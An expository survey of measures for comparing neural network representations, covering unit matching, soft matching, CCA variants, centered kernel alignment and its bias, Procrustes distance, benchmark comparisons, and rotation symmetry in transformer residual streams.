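In conv1, the two rules chose the same partner for most units, especially for those with high correlations. The best-matched units correlated at nearly 1. When Li and colleagues displayed the image patches that activated these units most strongly, the pairs looked almost alike. At the other end, the best partner that some units could find correlated with them at only about 0.3. The share of units with no good partner was larger in the other layers:

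| Layer | Units | Net1 units with no partner in Net2 correlated above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% |

A correlation of 0.5 is a lenient threshold, since a unit that meets it may account for only a quarter of its partner's variance. The growing number of units cannot explain the decline, because a unit in conv4 has four times as many candidates as a unit in conv1, which makes a high correlation easier to find by chance.

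Li and colleagues write in one place that average agreement is highest in conv1 and conv5 and lower in between, and in another that agreement is better in conv1 and conv2 than in the later layers. The percentages in the table fit the second description. Both are compatible with conv4 having the worst agreement.

Where the two rules disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggested that the networks might use different numbers of units for the same job. For example, Net1 might cover the variation among human faces with six filters and Net2 with five. One-to-one matching would then pair one of Net1's six filters with an almost unrelated one.

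Network C, in which two copies replace A's third unit, is a small example of this. Both copies correlate perfectly with A's third unit, but only one can be matched with it. If A had a fourth, unrelated unit, the other copy would have to be matched with that one.

### Groups of units that do the same work

Two groups of units can carry the same information even if no unit in one group has a perfect counterpart in the other. Suppose Net1 has two units with activations u and v, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and Net2 has two units with activations u + v and u + 2v. The best one-to-one assignment pairs u with u + v (correlation 0.71) and v with u + 2v (correlation 0.89). Yet Net2's activations determine Net1's exactly, since subtracting the first from the second gives v, and subtracting the second from twice the first gives u.

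Li and colleagues looked for such groups by predicting each unit of one network from a weighted sum of the units in the other. They penalized the sizes of the weights (an L1 penalty, or LASSO), which pushes most weights to exactly zero. With a strong penalty, each prediction must rely on only a few units. One-to-one matching is the extreme case in which it relies on one.

A good prediction would have needed many units if the networks had shared only a large common space, with no correspondence between small groups of units. In conv1, the average error was 0.170 without a penalty and 0.172 with a penalty of 0.001, even though that penalty made most of the weights zero. Li and colleagues chose a somewhat stronger penalty, which raised the error to 0.235 and left an average of 4.7 of the 96 units in each prediction. In conv2, predictions used an average of 2.5 of the 256 units and had an error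 of 0.392, compared with 0.372 without a penalty.

These results support the shared-groups explanation for conv1 and, less strongly, for conv2, where the predictions were much less accurate. They do not support it for conv3 to conv5, where the errors were between 0.43 and 0.48 even without a penalty. For comparison, the strongest penalty, which leaves little room for any prediction, gave errors of about 0.5. Li and colleagues did not know whether the later layers had learned different things or the fitting procedure had failed to find a good map.

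Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, precisely defined a shared group. They described each unit by its column of the representation matrix. The span of a group of units is the set of all weighted sums of their columns. A group in one network matches a group in the other if the distance from every column in each group to the span of the other group is at most a chosen fraction ε of that column's length. For example, the units u and v match the units u + v and u + 2v with ε = 0, although neither u nor v has an exact match of its own.

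Wang and colleagues used spans because the next layer takes weighted sums of the activations. If two groups of neurons have the same span, any weighted sum of one group's activations equals some weighted sum of the other's, so the next layer can receive the same input from either group.

The union of two matches is also a match, so one largest match contains all the others. An algorithm finds it by starting with all the units in both layers and removing any unit that is too far from the span of the units remaining in the other network. Because each removal can shrink a span and disqualify more units, the algorithm repeats the check until nothing changes. Wang and colleagues also looked for simple matches, which do not break down into smaller ones. Many simple matches with one unit on each side would mean that individual neurons correspond across the networks, while large simple matches would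 mean that neurons correspond only as groups.

They found very low similarity in almost all the convolutional layers they tested, which they described as surprising. Because groups of any size could match, this result makes it harder to attribute the missing partners entirely to comparing single units. But the definition of a match is strict. With ε = 0.3, for example, the other group must account for 91% of a column's squared length, so a unit that is 80% predictable counts as unmatched. Two layers could therefore share a great deal and still have a small largest match.

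### Soft matching between layers of different widths

Semi-matching, unlike one-to-one matching, can compare networks of different widths, but it favours wide ones. Khosla and Williams give an example with two three-unit networks, X and Y, and a six-unit network, Z, that contains a copy of every unit in X and Y. No unit in X resembles any unit in Y, so the similarity between X and Y is 0. But every unit in X and Y has an exact match in Z, so semi-matching gives both networks a perfect similarity score with Z.

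Their remedy, the soft matching distance, keeps the idea of shares but gives each network the same total weight. If X has Nx units and Y has Ny, each unit of X has a weight of 1/Nx to give away, and each unit of Y must receive a weight of 1/Ny. Let xᵢ be the activations of X's unit i on all the inputs, yⱼ the activations of Y's unit j on the same inputs, and Pᵢⱼ the weight that goes from the first to the second. The distance is

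d(X, Y) = √( min over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² ),

where the rows of P each add up to 1/Nx, the columns each add up to 1/Ny, and no entry is negative. When the widths are equal, the best P is again a one-to-one assignment. The distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, so two networks that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other.

The soft matching score, a version for correlations, maximizes the sum of Pᵢⱼ times the correlation between units i and j. In the example with X, Y and Z, each of X's units has a weight of 1/3, but its copy in Z can receive only 1/6. The remaining 1/6 must go to units that it does not resemble, so the score between X and Z is 0.5.

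Networks A and C, with three and four units, can also be compared this way. Each unit in A gives away 1/3 and each unit in C receives 1/4. One of the best ways to distribute the weight is:

| | C's unit 1 | C's unit 2 | C's unit 3 | C's unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A's unit 1** | 1/4 | 0 | 1/24 | 1/24 |
| **A's unit 2** | 0 | 1/4 | 1/24 | 1/24 |
| **A's unit 3** | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Soft matching assigns 5/6 of the weight to pairs of perfectly correlated units and the remaining 1/6 to pairs that correlate at 0.5, so the score is 5/6 + 1/12, or about 0.92. A and C compute the same function and have the same Gram matrix, but soft matching counts the duplicated unit as a difference. That is appropriate if one cares about how a network divides work among its units.

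Khosla and Williams used the score to test whether separately trained networks learn similar units, possibly in a different order, or only similar activation spaces whose axes point in unrelated directions. A rotation-invariant measure cannot distinguish these cases. With this score, rotating one network's activations should make no difference if only the spaces are similar. They compared ResNet20 image classifiers trained from different seeds and gradually rotated one network's activations. The score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. It also fell for pairs with different architectures and for pairs trained on different sets of images.

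Individual units recur across seeds more often than chance would predict, probably because the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, which makes the coordinate axes different from other directions. Even so, many units in AlexNet had no good match.

Soft matching still requires all of each unit's weight to be moved, even if the unit has no counterpart. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026) allow some weight to remain unmoved in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*. They fix the total weight to be moved at a fraction s and treat the row and column sums as upper limits.

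One simulation compared a reference population of 100 units with two candidates. The first contained counterparts of all 100 plus 60 units of pure noise, and the second contained 100 units, 80 of which had counterparts in the reference. Ordinary soft matching scored the second candidate higher, 0.415 to 0.339, while the partial version scored the first higher, 0.715 to 0.645. The partial version's ranking is better for measuring how many of the reference units a candidate shares, though someone who wanted to penalize extra units might disagree.

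The partial method needs a value for s. Kapoor and colleagues choose it by plotting the matching cost against the fraction left out and looking for a bend in the curve. They describe this as a heuristic that can fail when the curve is smooth. The method also does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

They applied it to two ResNet-18 classifiers trained from different seeds, then generated the image that most activates each unit. The two images in a pair were nearly identical for the best-matched tenth of units but differed for the worst-matched tenth. Rotating one network's activations lowered the score even when they kept only the best-matched units, so the earlier result does not depend on averaging over a whole layer.

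### Whether matching single units is too strict

Two networks could also have a low matching score even if they learned exactly the same features. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has units by using each unit for several features. One unit might respond to both cats and cars, which rarely appear together. Another network could represent the same features but combine them differently in its units.

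Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculated how much this lowers the score. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If a unit in one network represents a single feature and its partner mixes n features equally, their correlation is 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features. If one network groups its features as (1,2), (3,4) and so on, and the other groups them as (2,3), (4,5) and so on, partners share one of their two features and have a correlation of 0.5. These values are near the threshold Li and colleagues used to decide whether a unit had a partner.

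To see whether training produces such differences, Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to compress 64 artificial features into 8, 16 or 32 units. They could read the arrangement of the features directly from the weights. Among the features that both networks in a pair had learned, almost every unit's best match scored below 0.5.

They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each number will correspond to one feature. Matching these numbers instead of the original units raised the score considerably for the pairs with 16 and 32 units. With 8 units the score fell, perhaps because the two networks had few features in common.

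Results for full-sized image classifiers were mixed. In a ResNet50, sparse autoencoders raised the score between seeds in a deep layer but lowered it in an intermediate one. In a vision transformer, they raised it in both layers tested, with a larger increase in the deeper one. Longon and colleagues think intermediate layers may have simpler features with less superposition, so the autoencoder's errors lower the score more than separating features raises it. Because nobody knows the true features of real networks, they could not rule out that the autoencoders had built new representations instead of separating existing ones. Superposition is therefore a plausible reason for some of the low scores, but nobody has measured how much of the mismatch in networks like AlexNet it explains.

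They did not test language models, but they cite *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* among earlier studies of universality, which is when different networks have the same representations.

Neuroscientists disagree about strict matching for a related reason. Khosla and Williams compared image classifiers with human brain scans and found that linear regression ranked the classifiers much the same for every visual pathway, while soft matching separated them. They took this as an argument for stricter measures.

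Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) note in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* that the estimated number of neurons in the human neocortex varies by up to a factor of two between individuals, so matching neurons one to one would fail even between two people. They propose comparing a model with a brain using the strictest class of maps that still accurately predicts one animal's responses from another's.

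They first tested candidate maps on a simulated population of AlexNet-style networks, trained from different seeds and with the data in different orders. Soft matching predicted the responses of the same layer in another network less accurately than linear regression did. Although soft matching is stricter, it was also worse at telling layers apart, because it found little similarity between copies of the same layer. For example, it gave layers 2 and 3 a lower similarity score than layers 2 and 4.

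Linear regression had only moderate success in the intermediate layers. Thobani and colleagues then compared the inputs to each unit's nonlinear function instead of its outputs, and found that these were close to linearly related between seeds at every layer. The nonlinearity made the networks diverge, and the next layer's weighted sums made them converge again. A map that undoes the nonlinearity, applies a linear transformation and then reapplies the nonlinearity predicted the activations almost as well as a seven-layer network trained to predict them.

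This may explain why Li and colleagues' linear maps predicted activations poorly in conv3 to conv5. They fitted the maps to activations taken after the ReLU, where the networks may look less alike than they are. The evidence is indirect, because the simulated networks learned without labels and used softplus, a smooth approximation of the ReLU that, unlike the ReLU, can be inverted.

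## Finding the same layer in ten image classifiers

Two networks can also be compared by matching whole layers rather than single units. Kornblith and colleagues turned this into a test in 2019. They trained ten copies of a small convolutional network from different seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. For each layer of one network, they calculated its similarity to every layer of another and checked whether the layer at the same depth scored highest. Excluding the output layer left nine of the ten layers as candidates, so random guessing would succeed about 11% of the time.

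The test assumes that layers at the same depth are the most similar, which seems reasonable for networks with the same architecture and training data. Kornblith and colleagues called the test a sanity check. A measure that fails it is a poor choice for comparing networks whose layers have no obvious counterparts. The results depended mostly on which differences between activations each measure ignored.

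### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of one layer's units and a weighted sum of the other layer's units that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation. CCA then finds the most correlated pair of sums that are each uncorrelated with the earlier sums from their own layer. It repeats this until it has as many pairs as the narrower layer has units, so layers of 3 and 10 units give three canonical correlations. Researchers usually report the mean of these correlations or the mean of their squares.

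In the previous section, one-to-one matching could not perfectly pair the units u and v with the units u + v and u + 2v, but both canonical correlations between these two layers are 1.

CCA gives the same result after any invertible linear map, which means multiplying a representation matrix by a square matrix that has an inverse. Such maps include rotations, separate rescalings of the units, and mixtures like the one above. It is reasonable to ignore them because a change to the next layer's weights can cancel them. If the activations X feed into weights W, the next layer receives XW. Replacing X by XM and W by M⁻¹W gives XMM⁻¹W, which equals XW, so the rest of the network works as before. Raghu and colleagues made a similar argument in 2017 when they proposed SVCCA, a variant of CCA.

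Plain CCA gives a direction with almost no variance the same weight as the direction in which the activations vary most, so noise can affect the score. SVCCA (singular vector CCA) first applies principal component analysis to each layer, keeps enough components to account for a fixed share of the variance, usually 99%, and runs CCA on those. PWCCA (projection-weighted CCA), which Morcos and colleagues proposed in 2018, takes a weighted average of all the canonical correlations. A correlation gets more weight if its weighted sum has large inner products with the activations of the units in one of the two layers. Since the weights come from only one layer, swapping the layers can change the score.

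### When width reaches the number of inputs

Kornblith and colleagues proved that a similarity measure cannot distinguish wide layers if its value stays the same under every invertible linear map. Let X and Y be representation matrices with n inputs and p units, both of rank n. Rank n requires p to be at least n, and it means that no input's activation vector is a weighted sum of the other inputs' vectors. Any measure s with this invariance then gives s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every other representation Z.

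To prove this, we only need an invertible matrix M with XM = Y, because the invariance then gives s(X, Z) = s(XM, Z) = s(Y, Z). If p equals n, X is square and has an inverse, so M = X⁻¹Y works. If p is larger, we add p − n rows to X, chosen so that all the rows are independent, and do the same to Y. The enlarged matrices X′ and Y′ are square and invertible, so M = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible and X′M = Y′. The first n rows of X′ and Y′ are X and Y, so XM = Y.

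Three inputs and three units are enough for an example. Network A from the first section can supply X, but the input (1,1) has to go, because its activation vector is the sum of those for (1,0) and (0,1). The input (1,−1) can replace it. Y can come from an invented network with very different activations:

| Input | Network A (X) | Invented network (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |
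| (0,1) | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0.1, 0) |
| (1,−1) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |

In network A, the first and third inputs are closest, 1 apart, and the first two are 1.41 apart. In the invented network, the first two inputs are closest, 0.1 apart, and the third is about 1.4 from both.

Let M have the rows (0, 0, 1), (0, 0.1, 1) and (1, 0, −1). Multiplying a row of X by M gives a sum of the rows of M, weighted by the entries of that row of X. The first row of X, (1, 0, 1), gives (0, 0, 1) + (1, 0, −1) = (1, 0, 0), the first row of Y. The second row gives (0, 0.1, 1) + (1, 0, −1) = (1, 0.1, 0), and the third gives (0, 0, 1). M has an inverse, so CCA must treat the two networks as equivalent, although they arrange the inputs quite differently.

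Changing the numbers in Y would not have avoided the problem. If the rows of Y are y₁, y₂ and y₃, the matrix with rows y₃, y₂ − y₁ + y₃ and y₁ − y₃ always turns X into Y, and it is invertible whenever the three rows of Y are independent. In practice, the problem starts at a width of n − 1 rather than n, because CCA first subtracts each unit's mean, which removes one dimension.

The problem is milder for narrower layers. For n inputs, the expected mean squared canonical correlation between two unrelated random layers is the larger width divided by n − 1. With 1,000 inputs, random layers of 100 and 500 units would score about 0.5. Adding inputs lowers this score, but some convolutional networks have layers with more units than the training set has images. Kornblith and colleagues found it unnatural to need more images to compare networks than to train them.

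### Why scale should count

More inputs alone would not solve the problem if, as Kornblith and colleagues argued, the differences that CCA ignores matter. Their reason was that the amount of variance in each direction affects training. Even in a linear network, gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting weights step by step, learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Networks trained from different seeds also develop similar large principal components. A measure that ignores every invertible linear map gives the same score to two networks that agree only in their large components as to two that agree only in their small ones.

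They proposed that a measure should be unaffected by orthogonal transformations (rotations and reflections) and by isotropic scaling, which multiplies all the activations in a layer by the same positive number. It should still change when individual units are rescaled separately. Any invertible linear map is a rotation or reflection, followed by separate rescalings of the axes, followed by another rotation or reflection. A measure unaffected by both orthogonal transformations and separate rescalings would be unaffected by every invertible linear map, so the theorem would apply to it.

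In ReLU networks, a measure that follows the proposal can count rescaling a single unit as a difference, even when the rescaling leaves the network's function unchanged.

### Comparing every unit with every other

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) has the invariances that Kornblith and colleagues wanted. Its linear version starts by subtracting each unit's mean over the inputs, so that every column of the representation matrices X and Y averages zero. The Gram matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ are both n-by-n. Multiplying their matching entries and adding up the products gives a large number if the same pairs of inputs have large inner products in both networks. This sum can be written in another way:

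Σᵢⱼ (XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ (YYᵀ)ᵢⱼ = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F.

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and ‖·‖²_F is the sum of the squares of all its entries. Each entry of YᵀX is the inner product of one unit's column in Y with one unit's column in X. Comparing the two tables of inputs therefore gives the same number as comparing every unit in one layer with every unit in the other, squaring the results and adding them up. With 3 units in one layer and 4 in the other, there are 12 pairs. The order of the units doesn't matter because the sum includes every pair, and the widths can differ because units aren't matched one to one.

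The sum grows with the size of the activations, so CKA divides it by the values that each layer gives when compared with itself:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F).

The score is the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices, treated as lists of numbers, and lies between 0 and 1. Statisticians have known the linear version since the 1970s as the RV coefficient. Other versions replace the inner product with a different measure of similarity between inputs, called a kernel. The common RBF kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), decreases as the distance d between two activation vectors grows, and a small σ makes the score depend mainly on close neighbours.

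For networks A and B, with the original inputs (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), subtracting the means turns A's three columns into (1, −2, 1)/3, (−2, 1, 1)/3 and (−1, −1, 2)/3. The inner products between B's units and A's are:

| | A's unit 1 | A's unit 2 | A's unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B's unit 1** | −1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **B's unit 2** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **B's unit 3** | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |

The squares add up to 3 × 4/9 + 6 × 1/9 = 2. Comparing A with itself gives the same nine numbers in another order, and so does comparing B with itself. CKA is therefore 2/(√2 × √2) = 1. Network C has a fourth unit but also scores 1 against A, because the two have the same Gram matrix. Network A and the invented network from the theorem's example have a CKA of 0.62, although CCA did not distinguish them.

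### Results of the layer test

Kornblith and colleagues reported how often each measure picked the corresponding layer:

| Measure | Correct layer |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA without the division | 22.2% |
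| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| CKA with an RBF kernel, three values of σ | 80.6% to 99.3% |

The measures based on CCA did little better than guessing, except for mean CCA correlation, which did much worse than guessing and so must have consistently given a wrong layer the highest score. Kornblith and colleagues also tried keeping other shares of the variance in SVCCA, but none revealed the structure of the layers. Linear regression, which predicts one layer's activations from the other's, ignores invertible linear maps of only one of the two layers, and its accuracy fell between that of the CCA measures and CKA. Dividing by each layer's comparison with itself greatly improved CKA's accuracy, because without this step a layer with large activations scores highly against every layer.

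The theorem alone does not explain why CCA failed, because even the widest layer has fewer units than the 50,000 training images used for the comparison. It has 32 × 32 × 16 = 16,384 units if every position of every filter counts as one. Two unrelated random layers of that width would still score about 0.33, while narrow ones would score close to 0. This advantage for wide layers, together with the weight CCA gives to noisy directions, probably explains much of the failure.

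Transformers were an exception, because CKA had no general advantage on them. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten transformers to translate English into German and compared the 12 sublayers of their encoders, the parts that process the English sentence, using activations from four points within each sublayer. All the measures did much better than the 8% expected from guessing, with accuracies from 36.9% to 98.1%. Linear CKA ranged from 73.6% to 95.6% and mean squared CCA correlation from 87.8% to 95.3%. CCA does not favour some layers for being wide here, because the sublayers all had the same width and the comparison used far more tokens (words or pieces of words) than that width, 75,804 in total.

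CKA between convolutional networks trained from different seeds rose towards 1 as the layers became wider. Early layers reached high values at smaller widths than later layers did. Networks usually resembled others of their own width more than the widest network. These results suggest that wider networks depend less on their random starting points, but the bias described below also raises CKA as layers get wider and may have contributed to the increase.

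When Kornblith and colleagues made a network eight times deeper, CKA showed that more than half of its layers were very similar to the last one. As an independent check, they trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations. The classifiers' accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, as one would expect if the later layers added little.

### High-variance directions

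CKA and CCA compare the same directions but weight them differently. Let uᵢ and vⱼ be the principal directions of the two layers, written as patterns over the inputs, and let λᵢ and μⱼ be the variances along them. Mean squared CCA correlation sums the squared inner products ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² and divides by the smaller width. CKA multiplies each squared inner product by λᵢμⱼ before summing, then divides by √(Σλᵢ²) √(Σμⱼ²). A shared direction with ten times the variance of another in both layers therefore counts a hundred times as much in CKA.

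Suppose a layer has 10 directions with a variance of 10 each and 90 directions with a variance of 1 each. Deleting the 90 smaller directions removes 47% of the total variance, but the CKA between the original layer and the remaining 10 directions is √(1000/1090), or about 0.96.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, checked whether such deletions matter in BERT, an early transformer language model. They deleted principal components from its last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a linear classifier on the rest to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted a deletion as detected once it changed a measure more than changing the seed did. CKA did not detect the deletions until 97% of the components were gone, when accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). PWCCA detected them after about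 55% were gone, when accuracy was still 75%.

PWCCA failed a different test because it was too sensitive to the random seed. When Ding and colleagues compared BERT models trained from different seeds, PWCCA measured a greater distance between the two models' seventh layers than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA did not have this problem, but it was not sensitive enough to the loss of useful information.

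They found a compromise in the orthogonal Procrustes distance, an older measure that rotates one layer's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and then measures the remaining difference. After each layer is centred and scaled to a total squared length of 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2‖YᵀX‖_*, where ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The singular values of YᵀX measure how strongly the two layers share each of a set of directions. CKA's numerator adds up the squares of these values, while Procrustes adds up the values themselves, so large directions dominate the Procrustes distance less. In the example with 100 directions, ‖YᵀX‖_* is √(100/190), or 0.73, compared with a CKA of 0.96. In BERT, the Procrustes distance detected the deletions after about 85% of the components had been removed, when accuracy was 70%.

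One defense of CKA's weighting is that networks trained from different seeds share their high-variance directions. In a 64-unit layer near the end of their networks, Kornblith and colleagues found that the shared part had only about ten dimensions, the number of classes in CIFAR-10. CKA is therefore good for recognizing corresponding layers, but it is less suitable for checking that a change to a network has preserved all its information, because the low-variance directions may contain some of it.

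### A few distant inputs

Because CKA multiplies inner products, inputs far from the average have a large influence on it. Suppose 1,000 inputs have activation vectors spread evenly in all directions of a 50-dimensional space. If we copy this layer and move one input's vector in a new direction, to about 16 times the typical distance from the centre, the CKA between the original and the copy falls to about 0.5. Moving it further brings CKA close to zero, although the other 999 vectors are unchanged. The move doesn't affect the network's output if the next layer's weights are zero in the new direction.

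*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) cites work by Davari and colleagues that found this sensitivity in practice. Shifting a subset of the inputs changed CKA, and it was possible to raise or lower the score deliberately without changing what the network did.

A possible remedy is to use only the order of the distances between inputs. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) tests measures of this kind by perturbing 2% of the inputs and reports that they are robust, with a bound on the change that depends only on the share of inputs affected. The test assumes that a good measure should stay near 1 when 98% of the points are identical. That is sensible if the other 2% are errors, but if they are a rare group of inputs that the network treats very differently,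 a measure that barely changes may miss an important difference. Using only the order also discards how much the distances differ, as rank correlation does in RSA.

### Wide layers and few inputs

CKA avoids the theorem about invertible linear maps, but it still rises when there are few inputs relative to the width. For two unrelated random layers with P₁ and P₂ units and N inputs, the approximation that Murphy and colleagues cite can be written as

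CKA ≈ √(P₁/(P₁ + N + 1)) × √(P₂/(P₂ + N + 1)).

With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units in one layer, the expected score is about 0.07 if the other layer has 10 units, 0.50 if it has 1,024, and 0.71 if it has 250,000. If both layers are very wide, the expected score approaches 1.

The cause is the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which contains each input's inner product with itself. These entries are positive and grow in proportion to the width. In random data, the off-diagonal entries can be positive or negative, and their magnitude grows only with the square root of the width. The Gram matrix of a very wide random layer is therefore close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and any two such matrices are similar.

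The corrected version, debiased CKA, sets the diagonal to zero and adjusts the centring. For a Gram matrix K whose diagonal is already zero, each entry off the diagonal becomes

K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − rᵢ/(n − 2) − cⱼ/(n − 2) + t/((n − 1)(n − 2)),

where rᵢ is the total of row i, cⱼ the total of column j and t the total of the whole table. The rest of the calculation is the same as before. Unrelated layers now score about 0 whatever their widths, and individual scores can be negative. Kornblith and colleagues added this correction to an updated version of their paper, but Murphy and colleagues found that researchers continued to publish results with the uncorrected measure.

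The error can easily change a conclusion in neuroscience, where recordings are expensive and stimuli are few. Murphy and colleagues used fMRI responses to 720 images, with an average of 997 voxels in primary visual cortex and 112 in the left fusiform face area. If the voxels contained only random noise, the formula would give the two regions scores of about 0.76 and 0.37 against a very wide random layer. Someone comparing these scores could wrongly conclude that the layer resembled primary visual cortex more than the face area.

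Murphy and colleagues also shuffled the images in the brain data, so that the responses no longer matched the images shown to the network. Uncorrected CKA fell only slightly for fMRI and not at all for magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Debiased CKA was near zero for the shuffled data and slightly positive for the correctly ordered fMRI data. With debiased CKA, early visual regions also resembled early network layers more than late ones, consistent with an earlier finding. Debiased CKA showed no similarity for MEG.

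Comparisons between artificial networks can use many more inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) repeatedly drew 10,000 images and found that linear CKA between vision models was stable from one draw to the next. With a narrow RBF kernel, the scores varied slightly more, even with 30,000 images. A stable score can still be biased, because every sample of the same size raises it by a similar amount. Checking for this bias by shuffling one network's inputs takes little compute.

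### Comparing the measures with each other

The layer test scores a measure on how well it recognizes depth. Ding and colleagues proposed a broader standard: a measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that don't. They calculated how closely the ranking of distances between representations matched the ranking of their differences in accuracy, using 30,480 examples that varied in seed, depth and the number of principal components kept. The Procrustes distance consistently did well, while CCA and CKA each had the weakness described above. On one set of models that differed in accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data, none of the measures did significantly better than chance.

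Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared 19 vision models in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*. They trained a linear classifier on each model's activations and recorded its decisions on 20 sets of images, including drawings, faces and flowers. They then checked whether models with similar representations also led to similar decisions. The average correlation between the two kinds of similarity was 0.70 when representations were compared with Procrustes, 0.66 with linear CKA, 0.53 with RSA, 0.30 with linear regression and 0.22 with CCA.

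Some of the models were untrained, and some measures separated them from the trained ones more easily than others. Procrustes and CKA did this well, as did the models' decisions, which probably explains part of the high correlations. Soft matching, from the previous section, was best at separating convolutional networks from transformers, but this difference had little effect on the models' decisions. A researcher interested in architecture might therefore prefer soft matching, even though it did worse in this comparison.

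*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the largest benchmark, covering 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). Two of its six tests use models that differ only in their seeds and check whether differences in representation correlate with differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three check whether a measure can separate groups of models trained with different amounts of label noise, misleading shortcuts or altered inputs. The last checks whether similarity decreases as layers within one network get further apart.

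The following results are for BERT on film reviews and ResNet18, an image classifier, on photographs. In the label and shortcut tests, a score of 1 means the measure separated the groups perfectly. In the layer test, a score of 1 means it ordered pairs of layers perfectly by their distance.

| Measure | Labels, BERT | Labels, ResNet18 | Shortcuts, BERT | Shortcuts, ResNet18 | Layers, BERT | Layers, ResNet18 |
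|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Procrustes | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Linear CKA | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.55 |

Few researchers use Jaccard similarity to compare representations. For each input, it lists the nearest neighbours in each of the two representations, then divides the number of neighbours in both lists by the number in at least one. PWCCA ordered BERT's layers perfectly but almost failed on ResNet18. The CCA measures had shown a similar pattern in 2019, doing well on transformers and badly on convolutional networks.

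No measure was best overall. Averaged over all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity was best for vision, and measures based on nearest neighbours were generally best for graphs. Small choices in preparing the data also affected the results. In the label test on BERT, the Procrustes distance scored 0.49 when Klabunde and colleagues scaled every representation to the same overall size, and 0.86 when they did not. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) tested a newer measure on the same benchmark, but still no measure is best overall. That paper also describes the performance of similarity measures as very dependent on the task.

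## One language model written in two coordinate systems

The networks compared so far usually came from different training runs. Direct comparison can also fail between two copies of a transformer language model from a single training run. If we rotate the model's internal coordinates and adjust its weights to match, we get a second copy that has very different activations but produces the same output for every text.

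A transformer turns each input token into a vector and passes the vectors through a series of blocks. Attention blocks move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks process each token separately. Each block computes an update for each token and adds it to that token's vector. This running total is called the residual stream. After the last block, an output matrix turns this total into a score for every possible next token.

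The blocks connect to the residual stream only through matrices. Reading matrices turn the stream into the numbers a block works with, and a writing matrix turns the block's result into an update to the stream. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains that this is why we would not expect any single coordinate of the stream to have a special meaning.

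### Absorbing a rotation into the weights

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that many transformers allow any orthogonal transformation R of the residual stream. If x is the stream for one token, written as a row, the rotated stream is xR. The weights change as follows:

1. Multiply the embedding matrix, which supplies each token's first vector, by R on the right. The stream then starts as xR.
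2. Multiply every reading matrix W by Rᵀ on the left. The block receives xRRᵀW, which equals xW, so it works with the same numbers as before.
3. Multiply every writing matrix, and any bias added to its result, by R on the right. The update z becomes zR, and the new stream is xR + zR = (x + z)R.
4. Multiply the output matrix by Rᵀ on the left, which cancels the rotation.

A toy model has a stream of width 2 and one feed-forward block with a single ReLU unit. The block's reading weights, its writing weights and the model's output weights are all (2,1). The block divides the stream vector by its length before reading it. The rotation R turns the vector (3,4) into (5,0) and the weights into (2,−1).

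| Step | Original | Rotated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | (3, 4) | (5, 0) |
| Stream divided by its length | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| Input to the unit | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Unit's activation | 2 | 2 |
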